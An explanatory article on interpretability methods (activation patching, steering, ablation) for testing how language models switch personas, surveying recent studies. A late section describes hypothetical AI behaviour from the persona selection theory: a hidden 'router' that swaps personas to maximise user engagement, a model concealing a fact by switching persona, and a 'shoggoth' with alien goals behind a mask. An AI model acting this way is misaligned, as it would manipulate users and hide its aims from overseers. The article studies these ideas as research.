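# Causal intervention tests of persona switching in language models

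## What persona switching is and what happens in the model when it generates text

A large language model is a neural network that continues a text one small piece at a time. The text can require a particular speaker, and the same network can write as one speaker and, a line later, as a quite different one, a change called persona switching. In causal intervention tests, researchers try to find out what causes this change by altering the network's internal activity while it writes and measuring whether the speaker changes.

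Suppose a user asks a chat model what to do about a friend who has just fainted. If instructed to answer as a terse emergency nurse, the model might write that the user should lay the friend flat, raise her legs, and call an ambulance if she does not come round within a minute. If instructed to answer as an anxious beginner programmer, it might write that it is sorry, that it has only just started learning Python, and that the user could find somebody who knows first aid. The network and the question are the same in both cases, and only the one-line instruction differs.

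A persona is a character, with its traits, knowledge, values and manner, that a model's output expresses. Persona conditioning means setting a persona through the context, which is all the text the model has to continue. The context may contain a system prompt (instructions that an operator places before the conversation), a role instruction from the user, example answers, or earlier turns. A persona switch is a change in the persona that governs the output, either within one context or between two matched contexts. Unless someone asks for another character, a chat model writes as the default assistant, the helpful character it acquires in post-training. Post-training is the late stage of training that turns a text predictor into a chat model.

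Conditioning can change decisions as well as tone. *The Persona Paradox* (Abdullahi, Ghosh and colleagues, 2026) tested something close to the nurse half of the example. Five medical language models were given a single sentence naming a role, such as emergency nurse or emergency physician, while the rest of the prompt stayed fixed. The models then sorted patient cases into home care, routine care and emergency care. The emergency roles changed which answers the models chose. Accuracy rose by up to about 20 percentage points on emergency cases and often fell, by around 10 points, on primary-care cases. Choosing the emergency label more often could produce both changes, so the result doesn't necessarily mean that the models gained access to a nurse's knowledge.

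### Four kinds of switch

Luz de Araujo, Hedderich and colleagues (2025), in *Persistent Personas?*, write a model's reply at round $t$ of a conversation as

$$r_t = f(p,\ h_{t-1},\ u_t)$$

where $p$ is the system message that assigns a persona, $h_{t-1}$ is the dialogue so far and $u_t$ is the user's latest message. With $p$ empty, the formula describes the model without an assigned persona. The notation is useful because switches differ in which of these terms brings them about.

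In an instructed switch, someone names the new persona, either by changing $p$ or by writing "now answer as the programmer" in $u_t$. Experimenters can also run two separate contexts that differ only in the persona sentence, as Abdullahi and colleagues did, and compare the outputs.

Examples can also cause a switch without any instruction. If the dialogue so far contains three answers in a nurse's clipped style, the fourth will probably be in that style too. *ANIMASK* (2026), a study of models playing characters in simulated stories, includes a condition without a persona description. The model at first inferred its character from the story world and earlier scenes, then drifted away from it as the transcript grew. With an explicit description, the character stayed steady over the whole replay. Still, earlier turns alone can maintain a persona for a while. Fraile Navarro (2026), in *The Persona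 Is Still There, but Who Is Speaking?*, studied an agent named Paul whose software sent the persona in the system prompt only on the first turn. When that turn had been a conversation rich in Paul's character, the agent still spoke as Paul on the next turn in all 20 sessions.

One kind of persona switching is alternation between speakers, where a single text has two voices and changes between them at every turn. Older systems did this badly. *Am I Me or You?* (Shuster, Urbanek and colleagues, 2021) found that a dialogue model playing fantasy characters took on its partner's identity in about 6.5% of utterances, which spoiled roughly 35% of conversations. Giving the model more of the conversation as context did not help. Later models separate the voices to some degree. *Do language models accommodate their users?* (2025) reports that models adapt their language differently depending on which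 speaker they are standing in for. Models can also alternate between voices without being asked to. *Reasoning Models Generate Societies of Thought* (2026) reports that models such as DeepSeek-R1, which write out long reasoning before they answer, produce exchanges between perspectives with distinct personalities and areas of expertise.

Finally, a model can drift back to the default assistant as the dialogue grows, even though the system message $p$ that sets the persona is unchanged. Luz de Araujo and colleagues ran seven models through dialogues of more than 100 rounds as characters such as HAL 9000 and Blair Waldorf. The replies came to resemble those the same models gave without a persona, especially when the user asked for practical help rather than interviewing the character. The dialogues fitted well within the models' context limits, so the persona instruction was still in the input.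 Models can also drift away from the default assistant, as *The Assistant Axis* (2026) found in therapy-like and philosophical conversations.

### From tokens to logits

Nearly all current language models are transformers, and readers need to know only a few parts of a transformer to follow the experiments. The description below is based on *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues, 2024).

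The model first cuts the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and looks up a vector of numbers for each one, its embedding. The vector then passes through a stack of layers, often several dozen. No layer replaces the vector. Each computes something and adds the result, so the vector at a token position is a running total of the embedding and every layer's output up to that point. This running total is the residual stream. If $x_i^{l}$ is the residual stream at position $i$ after layer $l$, one layer does this:

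$$x_i^{\text{mid}} = x_i^{l-1} + \sum_{\text{heads}} \text{Attn}(i), \qquad x_i^{l} = x_i^{\text{mid}} + \text{MLP}(x_i^{\text{mid}})$$

The first addition comes from the attention heads, small units that bring in information from other positions. For each position a head computes three vectors: a query, a key and a value. It compares the query at the current position $i$ with the key at every position $j$ up to and including $i$, and turns the match scores into weights that sum to one:

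$$a_{ij} = \text{softmax}_j\!\left(\frac{q_i \cdot k_j}{\sqrt{d}}\right), \qquad \text{Attn}(i) = \Big(\sum_{j \le i} a_{ij}\, v_j\Big) W_O$$

Here $d$ is the dimension of the query and key vectors, and $W_O$ is a learned matrix that maps the weighted sum of values back into the residual stream. If a head's query at the current word matches the key at "nurse", the head adds a transformed version of the residual stream at "nurse" to the residual stream at the current word. Because the sum stops at $i$, a head uses information only from the current position and earlier ones.

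The second addition comes from the MLP, a small feedforward network that works on one position at a time. It can transform what attention has brought in, but it cannot read from other positions itself. *KV Cache Compression Through the Lens of Transform Coding* (2026) states that attention is the only operation in a layer that makes tokens depend on one another.

After the last layer, the model multiplies the final residual stream at the newest position by another learned matrix to get one score, a logit, for every token in its vocabulary. A softmax turns the logits into probabilities, and the model picks a token, appends it to the text and repeats the process. If the normalisation step before the final matrix is treated as fixed, the logits are a sum, because the residual stream is a sum. A researcher can then calculate how much a single head contributed directly to the logit for "ambulance"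 compared with the logit for "sorry".

### How the past reaches the next token

The model stores the keys and values it has already computed in a K/V cache so that it doesn't have to recompute every earlier position for each new token. During generation, it runs only the newest token through the layers. At each layer, it adds that token's keys and values to the cache and compares the token's queries with all the keys stored there.

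The model starts each new token's residual stream from that token's embedding, not from the final vector at the previous position. Suppose the nurse's reply and the programmer's reply have both just reached the word "the". The next step starts from the same embedding in both replies, and that embedding carries no information about either character. The information that makes the following word suit one character and not the other must come through attention, from the cached keys and values.

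Oomerjee, Fountas and colleagues (2025), in *Bottlenecked Transformers*, express this as a process with a memory. Writing $C_t$ for the cache, $x_t$ for the token that enters at step $t$ and $o_t$ for the final residual stream at that step:

$$(C_t,\ o_t) = F(C_{t-1},\ x_t)$$

The right-hand side does not include the previous step's $o_{t-1}$, which affects later steps only through the token $x_t$ it was used to choose. A recurrent network, the older design for handling text, instead passes a hidden state of fixed size from step to step and rewrites it each time. An ordinary transformer adds new cache entries and leaves the old ones unchanged.

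The cache saves time, and *The Residual Stream Is All You Need* (Qasim, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gives good reason to think it holds no hidden state beyond what the text and the weights determine. Keys and values are fixed functions of the residual stream, which is a fixed function of the tokens. In layers that attend only to a sliding window of recent text, rebuilding a key also requires its position in the window. When the researchers removed the cache from six models and recomputed everything from scratch, always taking the most likely next token, the models produced the same 30 tokens as before.

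A key or value from a middle layer is computed from a residual stream that already contains information from earlier tokens, so the cache holds more than a copy of the prompt. The entries at the full stop after "You are a terse emergency nurse" may therefore hold a summary of the character, which later tokens could use without attending to the word "nurse" again. The architecture also allows later tokens to attend to that word each time. Any persona state that outlasts a single token must take one of these forms or appear in the words the model has already written. A brief outside intervention can have lasting effects for the same reason. *One Token Can Be Enough* (2026) points out that a prompt affects later text through causal attention, and that a change to activations early in a reply may spread in a similar way, through the representations it modifies and the text it helps to shape.

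### Switching in the middle of a conversation

In *Modeling Complex Behaviors*, Jia, Jia and colleagues (2026) tested instructed switches directly in Qwen2.5-VL-7B, a fairly small model that accepts images as well as text. They used the Big Five, a standard scheme that describes personality along five dimensions. A prompt first gave the model one extreme of a trait, such as high Openness. After one round of dialogue, a second prompt gave it the opposite extreme, and the model filled in a 44-item personality questionnaire scored from 1 to 5. The table compares the model's scores after eight of these switches with its scores when it was given the same personality without an earlier one.

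| Final personality | Score without a switch | Score after a switch from the opposite |
|---|---|---|
| Low Openness | 1.00 | 2.30 |
| High Extraversion | 5.00 | 3.88 |
| Low Conscientiousness | 1.22 | 1.56 |
| Low Agreeableness | 2.00 | 2.33 |
| High Neuroticism | 4.50 | 4.38 |
| Low Neuroticism | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Low Extraversion | 1.13 | 1.13 |
| High Conscientiousness | 4.56 | 4.89 |

The model adopted the second personality, in that its scores for high and low targets were still far apart on every trait the table lists in both directions. The remaining effect of the first personality varied by target. Low Openness was much weaker after the switch than without one, and high Extraversion scored only half a point above the 3.38 that the model scored with no personality prompt. Low Neuroticism and low Extraversion showed no visible effect, while high Conscientiousness was stronger after the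 switch than without one. The smallest differences mean little, since the one for high Neuroticism equals a one-point change in a single answer.

Jia and colleagues conclude that previous and current personalities jointly shape behaviour. That description seems right, but the joint effect can fall outside the range between the effects of each personality alone. On a benchmark that tests whether models describe things an image does not show, the model scored 14.1% with high Extraversion alone, 23.9% with low Extraversion alone, and 29.9% after a switch from low to high.

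The design adds the second prompt to the conversation without removing the first, so the old instruction and the reply written under it are still in the context when the questionnaire begins. This matters more than the size of any residue, because the leftover Openness might come from a summary of the old character in the cache or from attention heads that read the old instruction again at every answer, and the scores would look the same either way.

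### Why the text does not settle the mechanism

Neural networks that behave alike can use different algorithms internally, even on simple tasks. In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) trained small networks on modular addition, the arithmetic of clock faces. Modest changes to the settings or the random starting weights led networks to learn qualitatively different algorithms for the same sums, and some networks ran several algorithms in parallel.

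It seems that language models can also share a trained habit while differing internally. In *The Model Organism Lottery*, Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026) used seven training methods to give small models the same quirk, such as a set of false beliefs about baking cakes, and tuned the training so that the quirk appeared about equally often. Tools for inspecting activations recovered the quirk easily from some models and hardly at all from others. This evidence is indirect, since a tool can fail because of its own limitations, and prompted personas may differ from trained habits.

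Ordinary conversation also tests very little of a persona. In one of Fraile Navarro's experiments, ten agents lost their system-level persona and then received a message that did not mention the persona's name, Paul. All ten replied with no visible confusion about who they were, but when asked directly, all ten identified themselves as Claude, the underlying assistant. In another experiment, agents that had visibly stopped being Paul resumed normal conversation after the user contradicted them. When asked who was speaking, only 1 of 18 answered as Paul, compared with 17 of 17 agents whose system prompt had kept the persona throughout. Direct questions revealed the change in both experiments, so this is still behavioural evidence, but it shows how easily a transcript can seem to come from a persona that no longer governs the output.

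Observing a model's activations without intervening on them does not necessarily show which role it is using either. *Do LLMs Experience an Internal Polylogue?* (Herrmann, Girrbach and colleagues, 2026) tracked eight reasoning roles, such as planner and verifier, as directions in the activations of four models. It compared the most active direction in each paragraph with the role that a separate model assigned to the text. The match beat a baseline that ranked the roles by how common they were, but only in two of the four models. The models may engage roles that they do not express in the text, or the directions may be poor measures of the roles, and the correlations are consistent with both explanations.

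Two networks could also produce the nurse's reply in different ways. One might store a summary of the character at the end of the system prompt and use it throughout the reply. The other might attend to the words "emergency nurse" at every step. Their replies could be identical, and would differ only if someone used activation patching to replace the stored summary with the programmer's and left the cache entries for "emergency nurse" unchanged.

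## How patching, steering and ablation test a causal claim

Replacing a stored summary of the nurse with the programmer's makes sense only if the activations contain something like a summary. Researchers usually look for one with a probe, a simple classifier trained to predict a property of the input from the model's activations. If a probe can tell nurse contexts from programmer contexts using the residual stream at the end of the system prompt, the activations there carry information that separates the two personas. This is to be expected, since the two prompts contain different words, and it doesn't show that the information affects the reply.

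A probe can find information in a model's activations that the model doesn't use, partly for geometric reasons. The MLP layers of GPT-2 small use a matrix to turn 3,072 hidden activations into 768 outputs. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023) point out in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* that at least 2,304 of the 3,072 dimensions therefore make no difference to the layer's output. A probe could find a persona in those dimensions as easily as anywhere else. Tanyel and Ayvaz (2026), in *Whose Effect Is It?*, cite a model in which a linear classifier can decode moral framing from the activations, although the framing has no measurable effect on the model's verdicts. To find out whether a model uses a piece of information, researchers have to change it and see what happens to the output.

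### Patching in both directions

In activation patching, a researcher copies an activation from one run of the model into another. Take the nurse prompt as the "clean" one and the programmer prompt as the "corrupted" one. The names come from experiments in which only one prompt leads to the right answer, and here they are just labels. The procedure in Zhang and Nanda (2023), *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, has three runs:

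1. Run the model on the nurse prompt and save its activations.
2. Run it on the programmer prompt and record the output.
3. Run it on the programmer prompt again, overwrite one chosen activation with the saved one from the nurse run, and let the model compute everything after that point as usual.

The output measure is typically a logit difference. Here it could be the logit for "Lay" minus the logit for "Sorry" as the first word of the reply. In *How to use and interpret activation patching*, Heimersheim and Nanda (2024) prefer the logit difference to probability because it is roughly linear in what each component adds to the residual stream. A component that adds 2 to a logit can raise a probability by 1 percentage point or by 40, depending on the starting probability.

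Dividing by the gap between the two unpatched runs gives the normalised effect:

$$E = \frac{LD_{\text{patched}} - LD_{\text{corrupted}}}{LD_{\text{clean}} - LD_{\text{corrupted}}}$$

A value of 0 means the patch did nothing, and 1 means it restored the whole difference. The table gives invented numbers for a patch at the full stop that ends the persona sentence.

| Persona prompt | Activation at the full stop | Logit difference |
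|---|---|---|
| Nurse | Nurse | 3.0 |
| Programmer | Programmer | −1.0 |
| Programmer | Copied from nurse run | 2.0 |
| Nurse | Copied from programmer run | 2.0 |

Copying the nurse's activation into the programmer run gives

$$E = \frac{2.0 - (-1.0)}{3.0 - (-1.0)} = \frac{3.0}{4.0} = 0.75$$

so this one activation restores three quarters of the difference. Patching from clean to corrupted, known as denoising, tests whether an activation is sufficient to restore a behaviour. The reverse, known as noising, tests whether the activation is necessary to maintain it. In the table's last row, the nurse run loses only a quarter of the difference when it receives the programmer's activation. The activation at the full stop is thus largely sufficient for the nurse's reply and mostly unnecessary for it.

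Restoring a component can bring a behaviour back even when breaking that component leaves the behaviour intact. Heimersheim and Nanda compare this to an OR gate, in which either of two routes is enough. In an AND gate, the behaviour needs both routes, so restoring only one doesn't bring it back, but breaking either one stops it. A nurse persona that reached the reply both through a stored summary and through the words "emergency nurse" would behave like an OR gate. Testing it only by noising, which breaks one route at a time, would make each route look unimportant. Real models also contain backup heads, which take over when researchers disable the heads that normally do a job. In one case that Heimersheim and Nanda cite, the backup compensated for about 70% of the loss.

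The normalised effect alone can also mislead. A patch that damaged the model until "Lay" and "Sorry" had equal logits would give an effect of 0.25 without making the reply any more nurse-like, so the two logits are worth checking separately.

### Layers, positions and heads

Researchers normally patch large parts of the model before smaller ones. They first patch the residual stream at each layer and token position, one at a time, to get a grid of effects. They can then patch the outputs of single attention heads or MLPs near the layers and positions where the grid shows an effect.

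Some patches give a perfect score whatever the mechanism is. Tanyel and Ayvaz prove that, for prompts of equal length with matching positions, copying every position of one layer reproduces exactly the full effect of changing the prompt. Copying the final layer's output at the last position does the same, because only the logits are calculated after it. Only smaller patches can locate a mechanism, and their scores can fall outside the range from 0 to 1. In Pythia-410m, a small open model, patching the adjective and verb of a film review produced about 120% of the effect of replacing the whole review.

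A saved activation also reflects everything the model computed before it. A late neuron that seems sufficient for the nurse's reply may depend on a dozen earlier components whose results are already included in its saved value.

Patching detects only components that respond to the difference between the two prompts, so the results depend on which prompts are chosen. Heimersheim and Nanda give the example of the sentence "The Colosseum is in". Patching from "The Louvre is in" finds components that deal with the landmark, while patching from the Italian version of the sentence finds components that deal with the language. The nurse and the programmer differ in profession, confidence and brevity, while a terse nurse and a talkative nurse would differ mainly in brevity.

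### Direct and indirect effects

The numbers in the table can also define the causal terms. The total effect of changing the prompt from programmer to nurse is 3.0 − (−1.0) = 4.0. The indirect effect through the activation at the full stop is the change when only that activation takes its nurse value, which is 2.0 − (−1.0) = 3.0. The direct effect, which covers every route that bypasses that activation, is the change when the prompt becomes the nurse's but the activation keeps its programmer value. It is also 3.0.

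In a purely additive network, the direct and indirect effects would sum to the total effect. Here they sum to 6.0, because either route alone produces most of the result. Reporting only one would hide this overlap.

An attention head also affects the logits both directly, because its output is part of the final sum, and indirectly, because later heads and MLPs take its output as input. Ordinary patching measures the two effects together. Path patching, which Ferrando and colleagues describe, changes a component's output only in the input to one chosen later component. This can show, for example, whether a head affects the reply through a later MLP or by itself, with the MLP only amplifying the result.

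### Changing a single direction

Copying a whole activation moves everything it contains. To change one feature, researchers assume that the feature corresponds to a direction in activation space, given by a vector $v$ of length 1, and alter the activation $h$ only along it. The amount of the feature present is the projection $v \cdot h$. Patching the direction replaces that amount with the amount from another run:

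$$h' = h + (v \cdot h_{\text{source}} - v \cdot h)\, v$$

Ablating the direction removes the amount and puts nothing in its place:

$$h' = h - (v \cdot h)\, v$$

However, setting the projection to 0 can put the model in a state it never enters by itself, for example when every normal activation has a projection of about 5. Setting the projection to its average over many prompts, known as mean ablation, is usually safer.

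In steering, the researcher adds a vector during generation. The standard way to get one is a difference of means. Zeng, Emami and Choi (2026), in *What Models Express, Suppress, and Resist*, prompted models to give responses that did and did not express a trait, averaged the residual stream over each set, and subtracted:

$$s = \bar{h}_{\text{with trait}} - \bar{h}_{\text{without trait}}, \qquad h' = h + \alpha s$$

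In the steering experiment, a persona vector was added at one layer on every forward pass, with strengths $\alpha$ from 0 to 2.5. Steering adds the same amount whatever the activation already contains, so it can push the model further along the direction than any prompt would, whereas patching can only set the activation's component along that direction to a value from a real run.

Researchers can also train the direction $v$. Distributed alignment search (DAS) adjusts $v$ until patching along it produces the desired output. This finds effective directions but also creates some of the problems described below.

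### Attention patterns and values

An attention head's output combines its attention weights, or pattern $A$, with the values $V$. Patching the head's whole output replaces both. Wu, Hu and Zhang (2026), in *Shared Weights, Selected Computations*, separated them by patching from run 1 into run 2 in two ways:

$$\text{pattern only: } A_1 V_2 \qquad\qquad \text{whole output: } A_1 V_1$$

One study of looped transformers, which apply the same layers several times, tested the language model Ouro-2.6B on texts about a letter that passes from person to person. In run 1, the model had to look up person C, who passes the letter to D. In run 2, C passes the letter to E, but the question was about a different chain that ends with B. If the attention pattern from run 1 carries only the instruction to look up C, copying it into run 2 should produce E, the answer that run 2's text gives for C. Copying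 the whole attention output should instead produce D. The pattern patch produced E in 71.1% of cases, and the output patch produced D in 93.8%.

Patching a head's attention pattern would change which earlier tokens it draws on in the run with the programmer persona, but keep that run's value vectors. If the head attends to the persona words equally in both runs, the patch would have no effect, and any difference in the head's output would come from the values. Researchers can separate the two in a similar way in the K/V cache by replacing only the keys or only the values.

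### Sufficient, necessary and normally used

A successful intervention can support three different claims. An activation is sufficient to induce a persona if inserting it makes the persona appear. It is necessary for the persona if removing it makes the persona disappear. The model normally uses it if, in unedited runs, the difference between a nurse prompt and a programmer prompt affects the output through that activation. People often want to establish the last claim but have evidence only for sufficiency.

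In *In-Context Learning Amplifies a Latent Symbolic Circuit*, Wessel (2026) had the small model Gemma 2-2B complete three-token patterns in which the last token repeats either the first or the second. Given no examples, the model followed the repeat-the-first rule 1% of the time. Wessel then averaged the outputs of 29 attention heads over runs with ten examples. Adding the resulting vector to the residual stream raised accuracy to 86%, but only to 13% when nine later heads were switched off. The vector could therefore induce the rule, but its effect depended largely on heads the model already had for producing the answer.

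Wessel had multiplied the vector by 25, though, and a change that large may not resemble anything in an ordinary run. A separate experiment copied the unscaled outputs of the relevant heads from a ten-example run into a one-example run, which raised accuracy from 17% to 88%. This is better evidence of normal use, because the model had computed those values from a prompt.

### Misaligned prompts and unnatural activations

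Patching by position assumes that each token position plays the same role in both prompts. "Terse emergency nurse" and "anxious beginner programmer" may not have the same number of tokens, and a difference of one shifts everything that follows, so the activation for a full stop could be patched into the first word of the question. Software doesn't necessarily prevent this. *reward-lens* (2026), a library for studying models that score answers, shortens the source activations to the target's length and copies the remaining positions. The simplest remedy is to choose persona phrases with equal token counts. Another is to patch only at tokens that have the same role in both prompts, such as the last token of the system prompt.

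Interventions can also put the model in a state that no prompt produces. Grant, Han and colleagues (2025) give a simple geometric example in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*. Suppose that all normal activations lie within a circle of radius $r$. Combining the horizontal coordinate of a point on the right edge with the vertical coordinate of a point on the top edge gives a point at distance $r\sqrt{2}$ from the centre, outside the circle, even though each coordinate is normal on its own. They found that several common methods, including patching along a difference of means, produce such abnormal activations in practice.

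A departure from normal activations is harmless if it lies in directions that don't affect later computation, but it matters if it activates mechanisms that normal inputs don't use. Corrupting prompts with random noise seems to distort results in this second way. In an experiment on where GPT-2 XL recalls facts, Zhang and Nanda compared adding noise with replacing the key words with similar ones of equal length. The peak effect was two to five times higher with noise than with word replacement. They suspect noise partly breaks the model's usual mechanisms and recommend word replacement.

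### The dormant pathway

Makelov and colleagues showed that a patch along one direction can give exactly the right answer through a route that the network never uses. Their smallest example has one input $x$, three hidden units and one output:

$$h = (x,\ 0,\ x), \qquad y = 2h_2 + h_3 = x$$

The unit $h_1$ varies with the input but has no connection to the output. $h_2$ is dormant, meaning that it is 0 for every input but would affect the output if it changed. Only $h_3$ carries $x$ to the output. Suppose we patch from a run with $x = 5$ into a run with $x = 1$, along the direction halfway between $h_1$ and $h_2$. The hidden state changes from $(1, 0, 1)$ to $(3, 2, 1)$, and the output becomes $2 \times 2 + 1 = 5$. The patch appears to transfer $x$ perfectly, but it works by using the variation in a disconnected unit to activate a dormant one.

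A similar pattern appeared in GPT-2 small, on unfinished sentences in which Mary and John go to a shop, John gives something away, and the next word should be "Mary". Patching along a trained direction in one MLP layer reduced the model's preference for the correct name by 46.7%, while patching the layer's entire activation increased that preference by 8%. Removing the part of the direction with no connection to the layer's output shrank the reduction from 46.7% to 13.5%.

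Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, reject the word "illusion". They applied the same removal test to $h_3$, the unit that does carry the signal, and the patched output fell from 5 to 1.8. The test is therefore a poor one, because it rejects the correct answer. They also note that the trained direction in GPT-2 changed the model's choice of name in at most 4.2% of cases, which they regard as a failure to find anything. Makelov and colleagues had already argued that a large shift in the logit difference matters even if the answer doesn't change, because several components usually contribute to the answer.

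I think comparing a direction's effect with that of the whole activation matters more for persona experiments than the dispute over the label. Tanyel and Ayvaz turn this comparison into a general rule. To a first approximation, if a researcher splits the change in an activation into perpendicular parts, the effects of the parts add up to the effect of the whole. One part can therefore have a larger effect than the whole only if the rest pushes the output the other way. Training a direction for maximum effect selects such parts. On one published benchmark, DAS directions typically scored two to three times as high as the whole activation. When Tanyel and Ayvaz instead trained directions to match the whole activation's effect, most of the excess disappeared. Under the paper's simplifying assumptions, directions from a difference of means should show no excess. That is encouraging for persona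 vectors, but the result covers patching, not steering.

It's harder to say how often dormant pathways matter in real models. Liu and Chen (2026), in *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, planted hidden pathways in four language models so that they knew which interventions worked through them. An edited activation's distance from its nearest normal neighbours was a poor guide to which successes were misleading, and it did worse than chance on a task about choosing "he" or "she". Holding later neurons within their normal ranges and checking whether the effect survived was a better test, although it often failed when every planted neuron stayed within its own range. In unmodified GPT-2 and Pythia models, at most 0.8% of successful interventions depended on out-of-range neurons. In Qwen2.5-7B, about 30% of successes on a grammar task did, but only for trained directions that Liu and Chen had deliberately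 kept away from the genuine signal. The problem thus looks uncommon for simple patches and more serious for trained directions.

### Many vectors with the same effect

Even a steering vector that works through normal pathways may not be the only one that does. For a small change, the effect of steering on the logits $o$ is approximately

$$o(h + \alpha v) \approx o(h) + \alpha J v$$

where the matrix $J$ gives the change in each logit per unit change in each activation. If some vector $v_0$ satisfies $J v_0 = 0$, then $v$ and $v + v_0$ have the same effect. Venkatesh and Kurapath (2026), in *On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models*, conclude that behaviour cannot single out one vector as the true one, because whenever such a $v_0$ exists there are infinitely many equivalents.

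The experiments covered five traits, including politeness and truthfulness, in Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-3B. Adding random perpendicular vectors to a steering vector barely changed the results. The experiments also compared vectors computed from a difference of means with vectors along the main direction of variation in the activations. For sentiment in Llama, the two vectors pointed in partly opposite directions, with a cosine similarity of −0.54, but their effects differed by only 0.19 standard deviations.

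The mathematical point is sound but limited, because $J$ changes from prompt to prompt and a vector that has no effect on one prompt may affect another. The experiments are less convincing. They compare two steered outputs, so two vectors that both did very little would also count as equivalent. That possibility is hard to dismiss when nearly opposite vectors have the same effect. Still, a working nurse vector shows only that some change at that layer can produce the nurse persona. It doesn't show that the model represents the persona by that vector, and two dissimilar vectors needn't belong to separate mechanisms.

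### Controls

Wessel's study includes most of the standard controls. Copying 16 selected heads, out of 208, from a ten-example run into a prompt with no examples raised accuracy from 1% to 56%. Copying random heads from outside the selected set left it below 1%, which rules out that any disturbance would help. This comparison is fairest when the random set is as large as the real one. The equivalent control for steering is a random vector of the same length. The real vector gave 86%, compared with 0.5% for random ones.

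A patch might also carry the answer itself and not the rule behind it. Wessel therefore used donor runs with shuffled tokens, which followed the same rule but shared no tokens with the target prompt. When Wessel patched only the heads that seemed to carry the rule, Llama 3.1-8B reached 83% with both matching and shuffled donors. In Gemma, shuffled donors gave about two thirds as much improvement as matching donors, so part of what the patch carried was specific to the tokens. In a persona experiment, the donor run could be the nurse answering a question about a burnt hand, and the target run could be the programmer answering one about fainting. If the patched programmer then gives brisk advice, the patch has transferred something more general than the words of an answer.

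Researchers should test an intervention on prompts that they did not use to design it. Anyone who searches hundreds of heads or trains a direction will find something that works on the original prompts by luck. Wu and colleagues chose their attention heads on one set of data and measured the effects on another. With personas, the held-out set should include new wordings of the persona instruction as well as new questions, because a vector built from a single sentence about a nurse might work only for that sentence.

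## Five accounts of how a model switches persona

Patching and steering are most informative when they test a definite claim about the mechanism, and there are five main claims about persona switching. A model might update the probability it assigns to each character being the speaker. It might move between points in a shared space of characters, reread the persona words at every token, or use a separate mechanism to select a persona. Or it might only imitate a writing style. Several of these accounts come from the idea that a network that learns to predict text also learns to model the people who write it.

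### Simulators and role-players

*Language Models as Agent Models* (Andreas, 2022) divides this idea into two claims. The first is that a model predicting text sometimes infers a partial representation of the beliefs, desires and intentions of whoever produced it. The second is that this representation causally affects the text the model generates.

Andreas illustrated both claims with an imaginary encyclopedia. One type of author believes a set of propositions A, another believes a different set B, and a third believes everything in both, even where they contradict each other. Each article has one author and no byline. Andreas trained a small recurrent network on 10,000 of these articles, each a list of ten propositions. A linear probe on the network's internal state at the fifth token recovered the author's type with 98% accuracy. When Andreas set the initial state to the average state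 from A-type articles, the network produced A-type propositions 89% of the time.

That last step is a small-scale persona intervention. However, a recurrent network has to store the author's type in its hidden state, so the experiment doesn't show where a transformer would store the same information.

*Simulators* (2022), an essay by the pseudonymous writer janus, distinguishes the network (the simulator) from the characters that appear when it runs (the simulacra). It compares the network to a law of physics, which governs people and rocks alike. A network that only predicts text could simulate characters with any goals, and one character could replace another as soon as the scene changed. On this view, persona switching is ordinary prediction, because a different context makes different text likely.

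Shanahan, McDonell and Reynolds (2023), in *Role-Play with Large Language Models*, add that a model need not settle on a single character. They compare it to a player in 20 questions who never chooses an object. The model gives answers consistent with its earlier ones, and if the user regenerates the final answer, it will sometimes name a different object that fits just as well. In the same way, a model could maintain a set of possible characters that shrinks as the dialogue goes on. The comparison works best for details the prompt leaves open, such as the nurse's home town, and less well for her profession, which the prompt states from the start. Shanahan and colleagues take no position on whether a network represents characters internally, so their description is compatible with all five accounts.

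### The persona selection model

*The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026), a post published by the AI company Anthropic in February 2026, brought these ideas together. In this theory, pre-training on large amounts of text gives a network a distribution over possible characters. Post-training then works like evidence about one of them, the Assistant. Each training example raises the weight of the versions of the Assistant that would have given the answer in that example and lowers the weight of the others. The result is still a distribution, so the context of a conversation can narrow it further.

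The theory explains why fine-tuning a model to have one habit can also give it another that has little in common with the first, except that the same sort of person would have both. For example, a model fine-tuned to use archaic bird names can start to answer other questions as if it were the 19th century, such as by stating that the United States has 38 states.

The theory leaves open what, if anything, selects the persona. Marks and colleagues describe a range of views. At one end is the "shoggoth" view, named after a monster from horror fiction, in which the network has alien goals of its own and wears the Assistant as a mask that it could drop in an unusual situation. At the other end is the "operating system" view, in which the network is a neutral simulation engine and all goal-directed behaviour belongs to the characters it simulates.

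The "router" view lies between them. Post-training might create a simple mechanism for choosing which persona to run, and its choices might serve an aim that none of the personas has. Suppose a developer trains a chat model to keep users engaged. The network could learn to do three things:

1. Keep a repertoire of personas with different personalities and interests.
2. Continuously estimate the probability that the user is getting bored.
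3. Swap to another persona when that probability is high enough.

This loop would search for a persona that the user finds engaging, even if none of the model's personas cared about engagement. Marks and colleagues expect any such router to be crude compared with the personas. Its aim would be predictable from the model's training, and the text at any moment would still read like some persona. In another of their examples, a network conceals a fact by switching to a persona who doesn't know it.

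Similar pictures have appeared on AI forums. *Hopeful hypothesis, the persona jukebox* replaces the shoggoth with a jukebox, a machine that selects and plays records. *Why do we assume there is a "real" shoggoth behind the LLM?* proposes "a giant pile of masks" with no true self among them.

The evidence in the Anthropic post is mixed. When Claude Opus 4.6 received a request for a poem about cats as plain text, without the usual chat formatting, it continued the request as part of a code file. This looks like simple text prediction and is evidence against a shoggoth that pursues its goals everywhere. But Claude Sonnet 4.5 showed preferences even when it was writing the user's words. In one test, the user's message offered a harmless maths task if a coin came up heads and a very harmful task if it came up tails, then broke off just before the result. The model continued with "heads" 88% of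 the time and "tails" 1% of the time. Across many versions of this test, the same network before post-training typically favoured neither result by much. A supporter of the operating-system view can reply that the Assistant's traits leak into other voices. Marks and colleagues think these observations settle little, and they describe themselves as "genuinely uncertain" about which view is right.

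### Belief updating

Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues (2026), in *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering*, treat a persona as a hypothesis. Examples in the context are evidence for it, while steering changes the prior, the model's initial credence in it. This account is attractive because it measures the effects of prompts and steering on the same scale. Steering towards a persona should reduce the number of examples needed to bring it out, by an amount researchers can calculate in advance.

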